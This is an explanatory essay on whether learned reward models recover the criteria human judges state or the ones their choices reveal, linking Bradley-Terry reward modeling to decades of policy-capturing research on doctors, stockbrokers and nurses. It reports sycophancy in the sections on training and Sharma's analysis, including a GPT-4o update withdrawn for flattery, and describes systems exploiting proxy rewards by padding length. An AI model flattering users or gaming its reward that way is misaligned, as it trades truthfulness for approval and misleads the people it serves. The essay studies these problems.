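# Can Learned Reward Models Recover the Criteria Human Judges Actually Use?

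## Reward models, cue weights and three possible answers

A reward model gives a numerical score to a response from an AI system, such as a chatbot's answer to a question. Developers train it on people's choices between pairs of responses, so that the response people would prefer gets the higher score. They then use the scores in place of human judgments to select training data, to rank candidate answers before a user sees one and, most importantly, to train other models. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes these uses.

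Psychologists would call the people who make the choices judges, because they evaluate cases. If asked what matters in a good answer, a judge will list criteria, perhaps with accuracy at the top. Decades of research on expert judgment suggest some caution about such lists, because the importance experts say they give to a piece of information often differs from the importance that best predicts their judgments. A reward model learns from the judgments and then replaces the judge. Does it learn the importance that judges state, the importance that best predicts their judgments, or neither?

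### How a reward model learns from choices

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the response that a judge preferred. Lambert gives a simple example in *Lecture 2* of a course on training language models from human feedback. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The judge prefers a response that explains Rayleigh scattering to one that vaguely mentions light and physics.

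Judges usually see both responses side by side and mark their preference on a scale. A five-point scale runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so judges had to pick one. Developers also give judges written instructions, which are sometimes very detailed. Little of this reaches the reward model. Lambert explains in *Preference Data* that developers commonly reduce the scale to a single bit, chosen or rejected. "Chosen" means only that the response beat the alternative shown, and both may have been wrong. Because human labels are expensive, developers also use labels from model judges, which are language models that compare responses in place of people.

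Judges do not always agree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) concerns how chatbots should use what they remember about a user. In its experiment, ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs of responses again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. This is a small sample on a matter of taste, but nobody can predict with certainty a choice that the judge might not repeat, so a reward model predicts a probability.

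The standard formula for that probability comes from the statisticians Bradley and Terry, who published it in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))] = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here r is the score of a response, and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten to both doesn't change it.

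Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which the formula describes judges. Every response has a fixed utility for its prompt. Each judge perceives that utility with some personal bias and picks the response that then looks better. The difference between the judge's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution. (Replacing it with a normal distribution gives Thurstone's older formula.) These assumptions cover how choices scatter around a score but leave open what goes into the score.

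To build the model, developers usually take an existing language model, the base model, and add a small layer that turns its internal representation of the prompt and response into one number. Training then reduces this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is 0.13 if the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to widen the lead of chosen responses over rejected ones, and the pairs that the model has in the wrong order have the most influence. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling* that training usually makes only one pass over the data, since further passes risk overfitting. The loss has no terms for accuracy, clarity or length, and the only information it takes from the judge is which response won.

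### The same calculation as policy capturing

A cue is a feature of the thing judged that can affect the judgment. For a chatbot's response, accuracy, clarity and length are all cues. Suppose that the score were simply a weighted sum of these three:

r = w₁ × accuracy + w₂ × clarity + w₃ × length

Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula, and the difference in scores becomes a weighted sum of differences in cues:

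P(A preferred to B) = σ(w₁ × Δaccuracy + w₂ × Δclarity + w₃ × Δlength)

where Δ means A's value minus B's. This is logistic regression, the textbook method for predicting a yes-or-no result from several measurements. Minimising the Bradley-Terry loss is the same thing as fitting that regression by maximum likelihood. Sun and colleagues trace the linear version to work by Springall in 1973, and they point out why reward models need something like it. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few to estimate a score for it alone, so the model has to work from features that responses share. A real reward model has a neural network where the example has three named cues. Its last step is often still a weighted sum, but of internal features that nobody has named.

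Psychologists have done nearly the same calculation on people since the 1950s, under the name of policy capturing. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) describes a study in which 81 British court judges made bail decisions in 41 hypothetical cases. Each case was described by nine cues, such as the seriousness of the offence and the defendant's community ties. Afterwards the judges ranked the cues by importance. Researchers traditionally analyse such data by regressing each person's judgments on the cues. This gives revealed weights, which are statistical estimates of each cue's importance in that person's judgments. A stated weight is the importance the person says a cue has. Self-insight is how closely a person's stated weights match their revealed weights.

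Policy capturing is closely parallel to reward modeling, but it usually starts from judgments of single cases rather than pairs. It also models one judge at a time, while a reward model usually pools the choices of many judges, so any weights it recovers primarily describe the group.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) provides a real set of revealed weights for AI responses. It analyses 137,113 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site where users compare two anonymous chatbots. The study regressed the votes on standardised differences in formatting and on the identity of each chatbot. One standard deviation more bold text went with 19% higher odds of winning, which is a weight of about 0.17 in the formula above. In a fuller regression on somewhat fewer votes, which also included length and measures of language, the figure for bold text was 11%. A revealed weight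 depends on which cues the regression includes, because the influence of an omitted cue can show up in the weights of the cues that tend to accompany it.

Policy capturing is based on the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model, in which a judge uses several cues to infer something that nobody can observe directly. Each cue is an imperfect sign of it, and many of the cues are related to one another. Brunswik worked mainly on perception, and Kenneth Hammond applied the model to clinical judgment in 1955. In one of the studies Hammond drew on, clinicians estimated patients' intelligence from the patients' responses to inkblots. Features of those responses were the cues, and the patient's score on an intelligence test was the outcome. The cues sit between the judge and the outcome like a lens. The model covers both how well each cue indicates the outcome and how heavily the judge relies on it.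 Often researchers can study only the judge's reliance on the cues, because no one has measured the outcome or because no right answer exists. This is the case for most preferences between chatbot responses. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) apply the model to these preferences, with a reader inferring how informative a response is from the cues it provides. A quality that a judge uses to evaluate responses, such as informativeness, is called a criterion.

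### An invented judge

A hypothetical judge says that accuracy counts for 60 points out of 100, clarity for 30 and length for 10. These are the judge's stated weights. A regression on several hundred of the judge's choices gives the revealed weights, which are 30 for accuracy, 20 for clarity and 50 for length, with longer responses doing better.

In one new pair, response A is correct, short and a little hard to follow, while response B is long and reads well but contains a serious error. A is 2 standard deviations above B on accuracy, 1 below on clarity and 2 below on length. Under the stated weights, A's score minus B's is 0.6 × 2 − 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7. The table shows the same calculation for a reward model with the revealed weights, and for one that training has left with weights of 10, 80 and 10, which match neither the stated nor the revealed weights.

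| Weights learned | Accuracy | Clarity | Length | A's score minus B's | Predicted chance that the judge picks A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 60 | 30 | 10 | +0.7 | 67% |
| Revealed | 30 | 20 | 50 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Neither | 10 | 80 | 10 | −0.8 | 31% |

(Dividing the weights by 100 is a choice of scale. A more consistent judge would have larger numbers in the same proportions.)

A reward model with the stated weights scores the correct answer highest. The other two models make almost the same predictions as each other, and both score B highest, one because B is long and the other because it is clear.

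### What it means to recover a judge's weights

If recovering judges' criteria means predicting their choices, the second and third models do about equally well on this pair. Developers mostly test reward models this way, by counting how often the chosen response in a new pair gets the higher score.

In a more demanding sense, the model should also reproduce the weights. A neural network has no single parameter for the weight it gives to accuracy, so researchers have to treat the model as one more judge, collect its choices on many pairs and regress them on the cues. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this in *JudgeProfile* for 21 model judges, predicting each one's overall choices from its verdicts on 87 attributes such as clarity and correctness. They caution that the resulting weights describe a model judge's behaviour, not its internal computation. When they gave one small model, Qwen3.5-4B,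 a rubric (a written list of criteria for grading responses), its agreement with the reference labels rose, but its fitted weights moved further from the weights that best predicted those labels.

Reproducing the process of judgment, the steps by which a judge gets from a response to a verdict, is more demanding still. Matching weights would not establish that a model had done this, because a regression can reproduce a person's judgments without copying the steps behind them. Psychologists call such a model "paramorphic". Hammond was slow to accept this limitation. In 1964 he and his colleagues wrote that clinicians' inferences were nearly identical to multiple regression. Dhami and Mumpower recount that in 1996 he admitted to having overemphasised the technique, which the lens model did not require.

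Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, measured how well a generative reward model matches human judges in both its final choices and the steps before them. Such a model writes out its criteria, gives a verdict on each and then makes a final choice. After further training that rewarded the right final choice without checking the earlier steps, the model's agreement with human choices rose from 72.75% to 74.93%. But the match between its criteria and those in the judges' own feedback fell from 30.18 to 27.43, and the accuracy of its verdicts on the criteria that did match fell from 58.62% to 54.28%. The comparison with people is somewhat indirect, since another language model converted the judges' written feedback into criteria. The steps that a model writes down also may not be the ones that produce its choice. Still, the result is evidence against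 the hope that training a model to predict human choices better will also bring its process closer to the judges'.

### Why the difference matters in training

All this matters more because developers also use reward models as targets, not just to rank pairs like the ones the models learned from. The simplest method is to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers adjust an AI system's parameters to raise its expected score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original system. Both methods favor responses with whatever features raise the score.

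An AI system trained on the invented judge's scores might find it easy to make its answers two standard deviations longer and far harder to make them two standard deviations more accurate. Under the stated weights, the extra length adds 0.2 points and the extra accuracy adds 1.2. Under the revealed weights, length adds 1.0 and accuracy only 0.6, so padding is easier and also adds more to the score. Under the weights that belong to neither, both changes add 0.2, while a gain of the same size in clarity would add 1.6. Training on these three sets of weights would push the system toward accuracy, length and clarity respectively. The judge would presumably endorse the first result on reflection but pick the second in a side-by-side test. Which of those two a developer should want is a separate, ethical question.

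Experiments confirm that the weights in a score affect the system trained on it. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) graded responses against lists of criteria and used the grades as rewards. Training with equal weights improved the win rate of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the AlpacaEval benchmark by 14.12%, while weighting the criteria by importance improved it by 40.87%. AlpacaEval uses a model as the judge, so the result does not show that the better weights match the ones people use.

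Accuracy at predicting choices can hide all of this. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert says that a reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and more into one number. Developers then optimise hard against that number. Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy on benchmarks "a proxy for a proxy".

A reward model could learn three kinds of cue weights. It could learn the revealed weights, which are those implied by the judges' choices. It could learn the stated weights, coming closer to what judges say they value than their own choices do. Or it could learn weights that match neither what judges say they value nor how they choose, even where it predicts their choices well.

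## What policy-capturing studies found about experts

Policy capturing began with an aim close to that of reward modeling. The "policy" is the way a judge turns cues into judgments. In the 1950s, researchers at Lackland Air Force Base in Texas wanted to assign people to jobs so as to maximise the total value to the Air Force. They had the mathematics, but they didn't know how much each person would be worth in each job. Counsellors were already making the assignments by judgment, so the researchers proposed to fit regression models to the counsellors' decisions and use the predictions in place of the missing values. Joe Ward, one of the researchers, told this story in a 1995 message that appears in the Brunswik Society's *Comments on the distinction between "policy capturing" and "judgment analysis"*.

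The Air Force plan needed only revealed weights. Psychologists who ran similar regressions on the judgments of doctors and stockbrokers often also asked these experts which cues had mattered, and compared their answers with the regression weights.

### From cues to weights

A study of back pain illustrates the usual procedure. In *Judgement analysis of case severity and future risk of disability*, Dwyer, MacNeela and colleagues (2018) studied 28 general practitioners (GPs) in Ireland. They first used textbooks, articles, patient records and interviews with GPs to choose five cues: the patient's back mobility, self-esteem, sleep, motivation and current pain.

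Next they wrote 34 cases about "James", a 45-year-old factory worker with five years of back pain and a fixed medical history. Only the five cues changed between cases, and a bar chart showed each one on a scale from 1 to 100. A common rule of thumb is to have at least five cases per cue, because each cue adds a weight to estimate. Researchers also often try to keep the cues unrelated across cases. If James always slept badly when his back was stiff, a regression could not separate the effects of the two problems on a doctor's rating.

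Each GP then rated all 34 cases from 1 to 6, once for the current severity of the case and once for the risk of future disability. Dwyer and colleagues fitted a separate regression for each GP and each type of rating:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × mobility + b₂ × self-esteem + b₃ × sleep + b₄ × motivation + b₅ × pain + error

The five cues vary by different amounts, so researchers usually standardise the coefficients. A standardised coefficient of 0.5 means the rating rises by half its standard deviation when the cue rises by one standard deviation. Dividing each standardised coefficient by the sum of all five gives relative weights that add to 100%.

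When rating severity, one GP's weights were 37% for mobility, 26% for pain, 23% for self-esteem, 8% for motivation and 5% for sleep. Another GP's ratings depended almost entirely on pain, with a weight of 98%, while a third GP's weight for mobility was 90%. Averaging the last two would give pain and mobility about half the weight each, which describes neither doctor. A reward model that pools many judges' choices could have the same problem.

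The GPs' weights also depended on what they were rating. Half of them gave pain the most weight when they rated severity. When they rated the risk of future disability, 39% gave motivation the most weight, though none had done so for severity. One doctor spread the weight over all five cues for severity but put 93% of it on motivation for future disability. Describing that doctor's weights without naming the judgment would be misleading.

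Dwyer and colleagues studied only revealed weights. To measure self-insight, researchers also ask the judge afterwards how important each cue was. The most common method, which the psychologist Paul Hoffman proposed in 1960, is to have the judge divide 100 points among the cues. Harries's *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (1995) lists several others, including ratings, slices of a pie chart and comparisons of two cues at a time.

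Researchers then either correlate the stated weights with the revealed ones or test how well a weighted sum using the stated weights predicts the judge's own ratings. The regression gives a benchmark for that test, since it finds the weighted sum that fits those ratings best.

### Measuring consistency

A fixed set of weights cannot predict a judge who rates the same case differently each time. One measure of consistency is R², the share of the variation in a judge's ratings that the regression accounts for, which runs from 0 to 1. In the Irish study the median R² was 0.80 for severity and 0.74 for future disability, so a weighted sum of five cues described most of these doctors' ratings fairly well.

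A low R² is harder to interpret because the judge may be erratic or may be following a steady rule that a weighted sum cannot express, such as treating a patient only when every sign is bad. Researchers can tell which by presenting some cases twice and correlating the two sets of ratings. A judge with a steady rule would repeat the same ratings, even though the regression fitted them badly.

Harries used both measures with 35 GPs in and around Plymouth, England. The GPs worked through hypothetical patients on a computer, usually 130 for each type of treatment, and marked on a scale from 0 to 100 how likely they were to prescribe it. Each patient's description contained 13 cues. The treatments were drugs that lower cholesterol, drugs that prevent migraine and, for some GPs, hormone replacement therapy. About ten months later, most of the GPs judged the first 30 patients again.

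On migraine, the two sets of judgments had an average correlation of 0.71, and the average R² was 0.64. On cholesterol, the figures were only 0.35 and 0.42. Doctors with a low R² also tended to be less consistent, and Harries found none whose judgments were consistent but fit the regression poorly, so it is unlikely that many were following rules the regression had missed. But the evidence for cholesterol drugs was still developing, and some GPs may have changed their minds in the ten months between the two sets of judgments.

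One GP never put the chance of prescribing a cholesterol drug above 35 out of 100. Both measures came out low because there was so little variation to explain, even though "don't prescribe" is a consistent policy. R² can also be too high, because thirteen cues with no influence would still account for about 10% of the variation in 130 judgments by chance.

Consistency varied widely in the earlier studies that Harries reviews. The average correlation between repeated judgments was typically around 0.7, but in one study from 1974 it ranged from 0.19 to 0.93. Rheumatologists in a 1983 study by Kirwan and colleagues averaged 0.97 when they judged how active a patient's disease was. (A regression applies its weights without such lapses, which is one reason why models of judges can outperform the judges.)

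### Two stockbrokers

One of the best-known studies had only two participants. Slovic (1968), in *Analyzing the Expert Judge*, asked a young stockbroker, Broker A, for the fewest facts on which he could comfortably base a recommendation. He picked 11 from the reports of Standard & Poor's, a financial information company. They included the dividend yield, the trend in yearly earnings and the ratio of share price to earnings.

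Slovic gave each cue two possible values, such as high or low. Eleven such cues can make 2¹¹ = 2,048 companies, too many to judge, so he used a balanced selection of 128. This selection works if interactions among many cues are negligible. Broker A and a colleague, Broker B, rated the companies at home over three weeks, from 1, a strong recommendation not to buy, to 9, a strong recommendation to buy. Each spent roughly ten hours on the task.

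Three cues accounted for 68% of the variance in Broker A's ratings: the company's prospects for the coming year, its price-earnings ratio and the trend in its quarterly earnings. Five of the 11 cues he had chosen had no significant effect of their own. Broker B's top three cues accounted for 62% of the variance in his ratings, and only the price-earnings ratio was in the top three for both men. Broker A had recruited Broker B because he thought they selected stocks in a similar way, but their ratings had a correlation of only 0.32.

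Some cues mattered in combination. Broker A counted a high dividend in a company's favour if its profit margins were falling, but against it if they were rising. When Slovic showed him this pattern, he explained that a high dividend makes up for poor earnings, but a company with good prospects would normally put the money into growth. Four of the five cues with no significant effect of their own mattered in combinations like this. The broker had been partly right to include them, even though a simple list of weights would make them look useless.

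After the ratings, each broker divided 100 points among the cues. How good the brokers' self-insight appeared depended on how Slovic measured a cue's importance. One measure was how far the average rating moved when the cue changed. Good prospects raised Broker A's average rating by 2.17 points, while good performance in the past year raised it by 0.43, a ratio of about five to one. The other measure was the cue's share of the variance, which depends on the square of that movement. For these two cues, the shares were 33.4% and 1.3%, a ratio of about 26 to one.

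Broker A's stated weights were very close to the first measure, and Broker B's were less close. Neither broker's stated weights were close to the shares of variance. Slovic preferred the first measure, partly on the grounds that experts ought to have some insight into their own weights. Because that assumption helped determine the choice of measure, a match between the measure and the stated weights cannot serve as evidence that experts have insight, though the assumption may be sensible.

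The choice of measure alone can make judges appear to lack self-insight. Suppose the invented judge from the previous section really used the stated weights of 60 for accuracy, 30 for clarity and 10 for length. If the cues were unrelated and equally variable, their shares of the explained variance would be about 78%, 20% and 2%. A researcher who compared these shares with the stated weights would wrongly conclude that the judge had exaggerated the importance of clarity and length.

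### Rheumatoid arthritis and cholesterol

Comparing predictions avoids this problem, since stated weights that describe a judge well should also predict the judge's ratings well. Kirwan and colleagues made this comparison in a 1986 study, summarised by Harries. They gave 89 doctors 50 cases of rheumatoid arthritis with ten cues each, and asked them to weight the cues by dividing 100 points among them. Regressions accounted for an average of 73% of the variation in the doctors' judgments. The doctors' stated weights accounted for only 39%, slightly less than the 41% for equal weights. Equal weights predicted the judgments of 49 of the 89 doctors better than their stated weights did.

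Part of the gap between 39% and 73% arises because regression weights are fitted to the same judgments they are then scored on, while stated weights are not. The standard correction for the number of cues lowers the 73% to about 66%, which still leaves a large gap. Other researchers have tested both kinds of weights on new cases, and the regression weights still predicted better.

The GPs in Plymouth rated the importance of each cue from 0 to 10 after each task. Their stated weights matched the revealed ones moderately well, but they overrated certain cues. On average, only four of the 12 or 13 cues in Harries's studies had a statistically detectable influence on a doctor's judgments. Harries rejected the explanation that the mismatch came merely from using a weighted sum to describe more complicated thinking.

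A further experiment suggests a better explanation. Harries hid the cues and let the doctors choose which to reveal before they decided whether to prescribe. Their stated weights were closer to what they looked at than to what affected their decisions. The same could happen when people judge AI responses. A person who checks every answer for mistakes might sincerely call accuracy the most important criterion, even if most pairs contain no mistakes and the choice depends on something else.

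### The pattern and its size

Two reviews shaped how psychologists think about these results. In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein concluded that judges overestimate the importance of minor cues and underestimate the few that matter most. In 1988, Annica and Berndt Brehmer listed five general findings: weighted sums describe judgments adequately, and judges are inconsistent, differ widely from one another, use few cues, and have little self-insight. The Brehmers also questioned these findings because researchers had rarely controlled for the design of their studies.

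Plenty of evidence indicates that judges rely on few cues. In the studies Harries collects, people with 64 cues available used six to nine of them, and people with 19 used between one and six. Rheumatologists with ten cues used five on average. In a 1970 study, 98% of participants reported using all four available cues, but only 26% did so according to a statistical test.

Here, however, a cue counts as "used" only if its coefficient is significantly different from zero. For a typical GP in the cholesterol task, a standardised coefficient below about 0.14 would usually fail that test, so a doctor could give several cues a little weight each and appear to ignore them all. Correlations among the cues make the count even less certain. Phelps and Shanteau found in 1978 that judges seemed to use at most three cues when the cues were correlated, but the same judges used nine to eleven when the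 cues were independent. It is therefore much safer to claim that a few cues account for most of the prediction than that judges ignore the rest.

There is also good evidence that experts differ from one another. Harries measured agreement among the GPs on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and they scored 0.56 on migraine and only 0.25 on cholesterol. Their stated weights agreed more closely than their revealed weights did, and studies of other doctors found the same. Perhaps doctors learn similar accounts of good practice in training but apply them differently. If the same is true of people who compare AI responses, their written criteria will make them look more alike than their choices do.

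The size of the gap between stated and revealed weights is harder to determine. The table gives results from four sets of judgments in Harries's review. In Cook and Stewart's 1975 study, university staff and graduate students judged applications for financial aid or graduate school and stated their weights in seven ways. Fisch and colleagues studied doctors' judgments of depression in 1981.

| Judgment | Cues | Variation explained by stated weights | Variation explained by regression |
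|---|---|---|---|
| Financial aid (Cook and Stewart) | 3 | 72–76% | 79–83% |
| Graduate school (Cook and Stewart) | 7 | 49–58% | 67–76% |
| Depression (Fisch and colleagues) | 8 | 49% | 75% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis (Kirwan and colleagues) | 10 | 39% | 73% |

In Cook and Stewart, the gap was 4 to 10 percentage points with three cues and 15 to 22 with seven cues. The ranges cover the seven ways of stating weights, which made little difference. People may lose track of their weights when there are more cues, but the two tasks also called for different kinds of judgment. In a 1992 study of students assessing possible room-mates, Reilly and Doherty found better self-insight with 12 cues than with six. Harries suggests that the number of cues matters less than how many of them are unimportant. People tend to spread their points fairly evenly, so they appear to have much more self-insight when their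 judgments depend on most of the cues than when one or two cues dominate.

Direct correlations between stated and revealed weights vary even more. The average was 0.20 for students judging jobs with 19 cues, and about 0.73 for students judging room-mates with 12 realistically correlated cues. In an experiment by Luckett and Hirst, the averages for four groups ranged from 0.76 to 0.86. Within a single study, some people have good self-insight and others very little. Harries calls the typical level moderate, and the Brehmers were reluctant to specify one. Later work has found more favourable evidence of self-insight. For example, judges recognised their own weights in some tests, and *Information acquisition and cognitive processes during strategic decision-making* (Pizzo, Fosgaard and colleagues, 2022) found that stated and revealed importance agreed.

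Given these results, researchers who train reward models can't safely assume that the weights people state are the ones behind their choices, or that they aren't. When only a few cues are important, the two sets of weights may be so close that a reward model would be unlikely to learn one without the other. The two sets differ greatly mainly when judges name many criteria but act on only a few.

### How well the results carry over to real settings

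Most of these judges evaluated descriptions rather than real patients or companies, though this may matter less than it seems. When Kirwan and colleagues wrote up real patients as cases, the rheumatologists' judgments of the patients and the written cases had an average correlation of 0.9. But diagnoses of ear infections agreed only moderately between real consultations and written versions. Another study found little relationship between doctors' referral rates on paper and in practice, though Harries points out that the two sets of patients may have been quite different.

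In *Capturing judgement strategies in risk assessments with improved quality of clinical information*, Yang and Thompson (2016) tested whether realism affects the weights. They asked 34 experienced nurses and 63 nursing students to judge whether patients were at risk of sudden deterioration, based on five vital signs. Everyone judged the same 25 cases, first in a booklet and then on a computerised mannequin with a bedside monitor. From booklet to mannequin, the median weight went from 24.5% to 23.6% for level of consciousness, from 27.5% to 28.0% for breathing rate, and from 14.9% to 15.8% for temperature. Yang and Thompson stress the changes, and experienced nurses did pay more attention to breathing rate with the mannequin, but overall the weights changed little. Memory could explain part of that stability, because the booklet always came first. The mannequin was also less realistic than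 a busy ward.

The mixture of cases is a more serious problem. If every patient in a study had nearly the same cholesterol level, cholesterol could explain almost none of the variation in prescribing, even for a doctor who cared about little else. Harries therefore had to avoid levels so low that no GP would treat them and levels so high that every GP would. Correlations among the cues matter too. *Measuring the importance of cues in policy capturing* (1982) reports an experiment in which 14 people judged sets of cases with three different patterns of correlation. Their standardised weights changed significantly between patterns, but their unstandardised weights, which give the change in rating per unit of a cue, did not. Some apparent changes in what a judge values may therefore result from changes in the cases.

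Researchers often make the cues independent to separate their effects, but real cues tend to be correlated. Tom Stewart, a specialist in the analysis of judgment, complained in the Brunswik Society comments that policy capturing often gives people unfamiliar tasks and generally leaves out how the cues relate to the outcome. Yang and Thompson included the outcome, using cases from real patients whose later condition was known. Temperature deserved a weight of only about 5%, a third of what the nurses gave it, so a model that recovered the nurses' revealed weights perfectly would have copied this mistake.

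The researcher's choice of cues also limits what a study can find. GPs may know a patient for years and notice things in a consultation that no list of 13 cues includes. Written cases lack this information, but with real patients it can affect the doctor's decision without appearing in the regression, or distort the weights of the cues that do appear. Studies of AI responses, such as the one of the French chatbot votes, have the same problem as studies of real patients, because nobody has a complete list of the cues in the responses.

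## The case that reward models recover revealed weights

Suppose two judges compare the same 10,000 pairs of responses and pick the same winner every time, but one says that accuracy matters most and the other says that clarity does. Their choices produce identical training data, so reward models trained on each judge's choices would be the same, apart from randomness in training. The judges' opinions about their own criteria cannot affect the result, because the data don't contain them.

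The simplest argument that reward models recover revealed weights rests on the Bradley-Terry loss, which, given enough data, is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often judges choose each response. If long responses win more often than their other qualities would explain, a model that ignores length will predict badly, and training will correct it. This happens whether or not the judges notice, admit or approve of the effect of length on their choices. A base model may start with its own biases, but on this view enough data on judges' choices will outweigh them.

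### Sycophancy

The usual example of an influence that judges would disown is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of the truth. Much of the discussion goes back to a 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues. As *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts, they analysed preference data from Anthropic and found that judges were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising AI systems against models of those preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. The problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model so flattering that it was unreliable.

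Many judges would list accuracy as their top criterion, and few would list agreement with the user at all. Those stated weights would not have led a reward model to sacrifice accuracy for agreement.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation. Judges report only which response is better, and responses that seem good for other reasons also tend to agree with the user, so the reward model learns to reward agreement itself. The paper concludes that no amount of preference data can solve this. That seems too strong, since pairs in which the user is wrong and only one response points it out would separate agreement from accuracy, if judges notice the error and care about it. More data would not help if judges preferred the agreeable answer even then, and Sharma and colleagues found that they sometimes do.

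*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that when sycophancy increases during training, it is often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimisation algorithm or some interaction between them is responsible. The GPT-4o episode therefore doesn't establish much about reward models on its own. The analysis of Anthropic's data is stronger evidence because it found the preference for sycophancy in people's choices, before any reward model was involved.

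### How a model can beat the judge it copies

If a reward model learns judges' revealed weights, it should also apply them more consistently than the judges do. Psychologists have studied this effect since the 1960s by replacing a judge with a regression model of the judge's own decisions, a method they call "bootstrapping" (unrelated to the statistical resampling method of the same name). They claim, surprisingly, that the model is often more accurate than the judge.

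The classic demonstration is Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Paul Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge whether 861 psychiatric patients were psychotic or neurotic from their 11 scores on a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Goldberg regressed each psychologist's ratings on those scores, without using the patients' existing diagnoses. He then checked how well the psychologists and their models predicted the diagnoses.

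The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model's predictions. The gain was small but consistent, with 86% of the models predicting the diagnoses better than the psychologist they were based on. It also didn't depend on testing the models on the cases used to build them. When Goldberg fitted each model to a seventh of the cases and tested it on the rest, 79% of the models still did better. He argued that boredom, fatigue and distraction add random error to clinicians' ratings, and that a regression leaves most of this error out.

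The lens model equation describes when this works:

r_a = G × R_e × R_s + C × √(1 − R_e²) × √(1 − R_s²)

The judge's accuracy, r_a, is the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes. R_e measures how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the outcome. R_s, the square root of the R² that policy-capturing studies report, measures how well another weighted sum predicts the judgments. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions, so it is high when the judge's weights are close to those that best predict the outcome. C is the correlation between the errors of those two predictions. It is positive if the judge knows something useful that the weighted sums miss, such as an informative combination of cues or a cue that the researcher left out.

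If G, R_e and R_s are all 0.8 and C is zero, the judge's accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. A model of the judge has the same weights but applies them with perfect consistency, so R_s becomes 1 and its accuracy is G × R_e, or 0.64. The whole gain comes from consistency. To match the model, the judge would need a C of about 0.36, which means quite a lot of useful knowledge that the model lacks.

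These numbers are close to real averages. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined results from 78 papers and 259 judgment tasks (249 in the version published in 2008). The means were 0.81 for G, 0.79 for R_e, 0.80 for R_s and 0.05 for C. Judges had an average accuracy of 0.55, and their models would have had 0.64. The 0.64 is calculated from the equation, and Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge that a proper test needs new cases.

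Models beat novices by 0.11 on average but experts by only 0.01. The mean C was 0.17 for experts and 0.03 for novices, so experts seem to have known more that the weighted sums could not capture. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, found a similar pattern in studies that gave judges no feedback. Models did better than judges on 42 of 52 tasks, with an average gain of 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. Judges sometimes won clearly, as in one study where clinicians who estimated intelligence from inkblot tests beat their models by 0.17.

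A reward model might copy experts better than a regression, because a neural network isn't limited to a weighted sum of a few named cues. A simple list of weights couldn't capture the preference of Slovic's stockbroker, who liked high dividends only when profit margins were falling, but a network trained on enough of his choices might. The network would still miss anything a judge knows that isn't in the prompt or responses.

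Reward models usually pool many judges, which also reduces inconsistency. When Goldberg averaged the ratings of all 29 psychologists for each patient, the correlation with the diagnoses rose to 0.35. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33, since averaging had already removed much of the random error. Developers of reward models rarely have 29 opinions on each pair, and often have only one, so their models have more random error to remove by averaging across different pairs that share the same features.

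Neither method corrects a mistake that the judges share. Goldberg quotes a warning from Cronbach and Gleser that if judges have common misconceptions about some piece of information, a model of them will misuse it too. In Goldberg's own results, removing the typical psychologist's inconsistency raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.31, but the best weights for the 11 scores would have raised it to 0.46. Bootstrapping doesn't correct the weights, so it missed most of the possible improvement.

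Most preferences between chatbot responses have no outcome to check against, so it is not directly meaningful to call a reward model more accurate than the judge, but the same mechanism applies. A judge who tends to favour agreeable answers will sometimes choose the more accurate one instead, while a reward model with the same weights scores the agreeable answer higher every time.

### Finding the weights in preference data

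Researchers normally have to decide which cues to measure before they can estimate revealed weights. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) developed a way to find the cues in the data instead. They applied it to seven preference datasets, including HH-RLHF (the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues analysed) and votes from LMArena, a site where users compare anonymous chatbots.

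The method first turns each response into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's captures how the two differ, but in a form that people can't read. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. This restriction pushes each feature towards a single recognisable contrast, such as whether a response uses emojis.

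Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what distinguishes the responses. Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the feature only if the resulting labels correlate significantly with the feature's values. The method doesn't use the judges' choices until the last step, a logistic regression of the choices on each feature, controlling for length. This step is policy capturing, except that nobody chose the cues beforehand.

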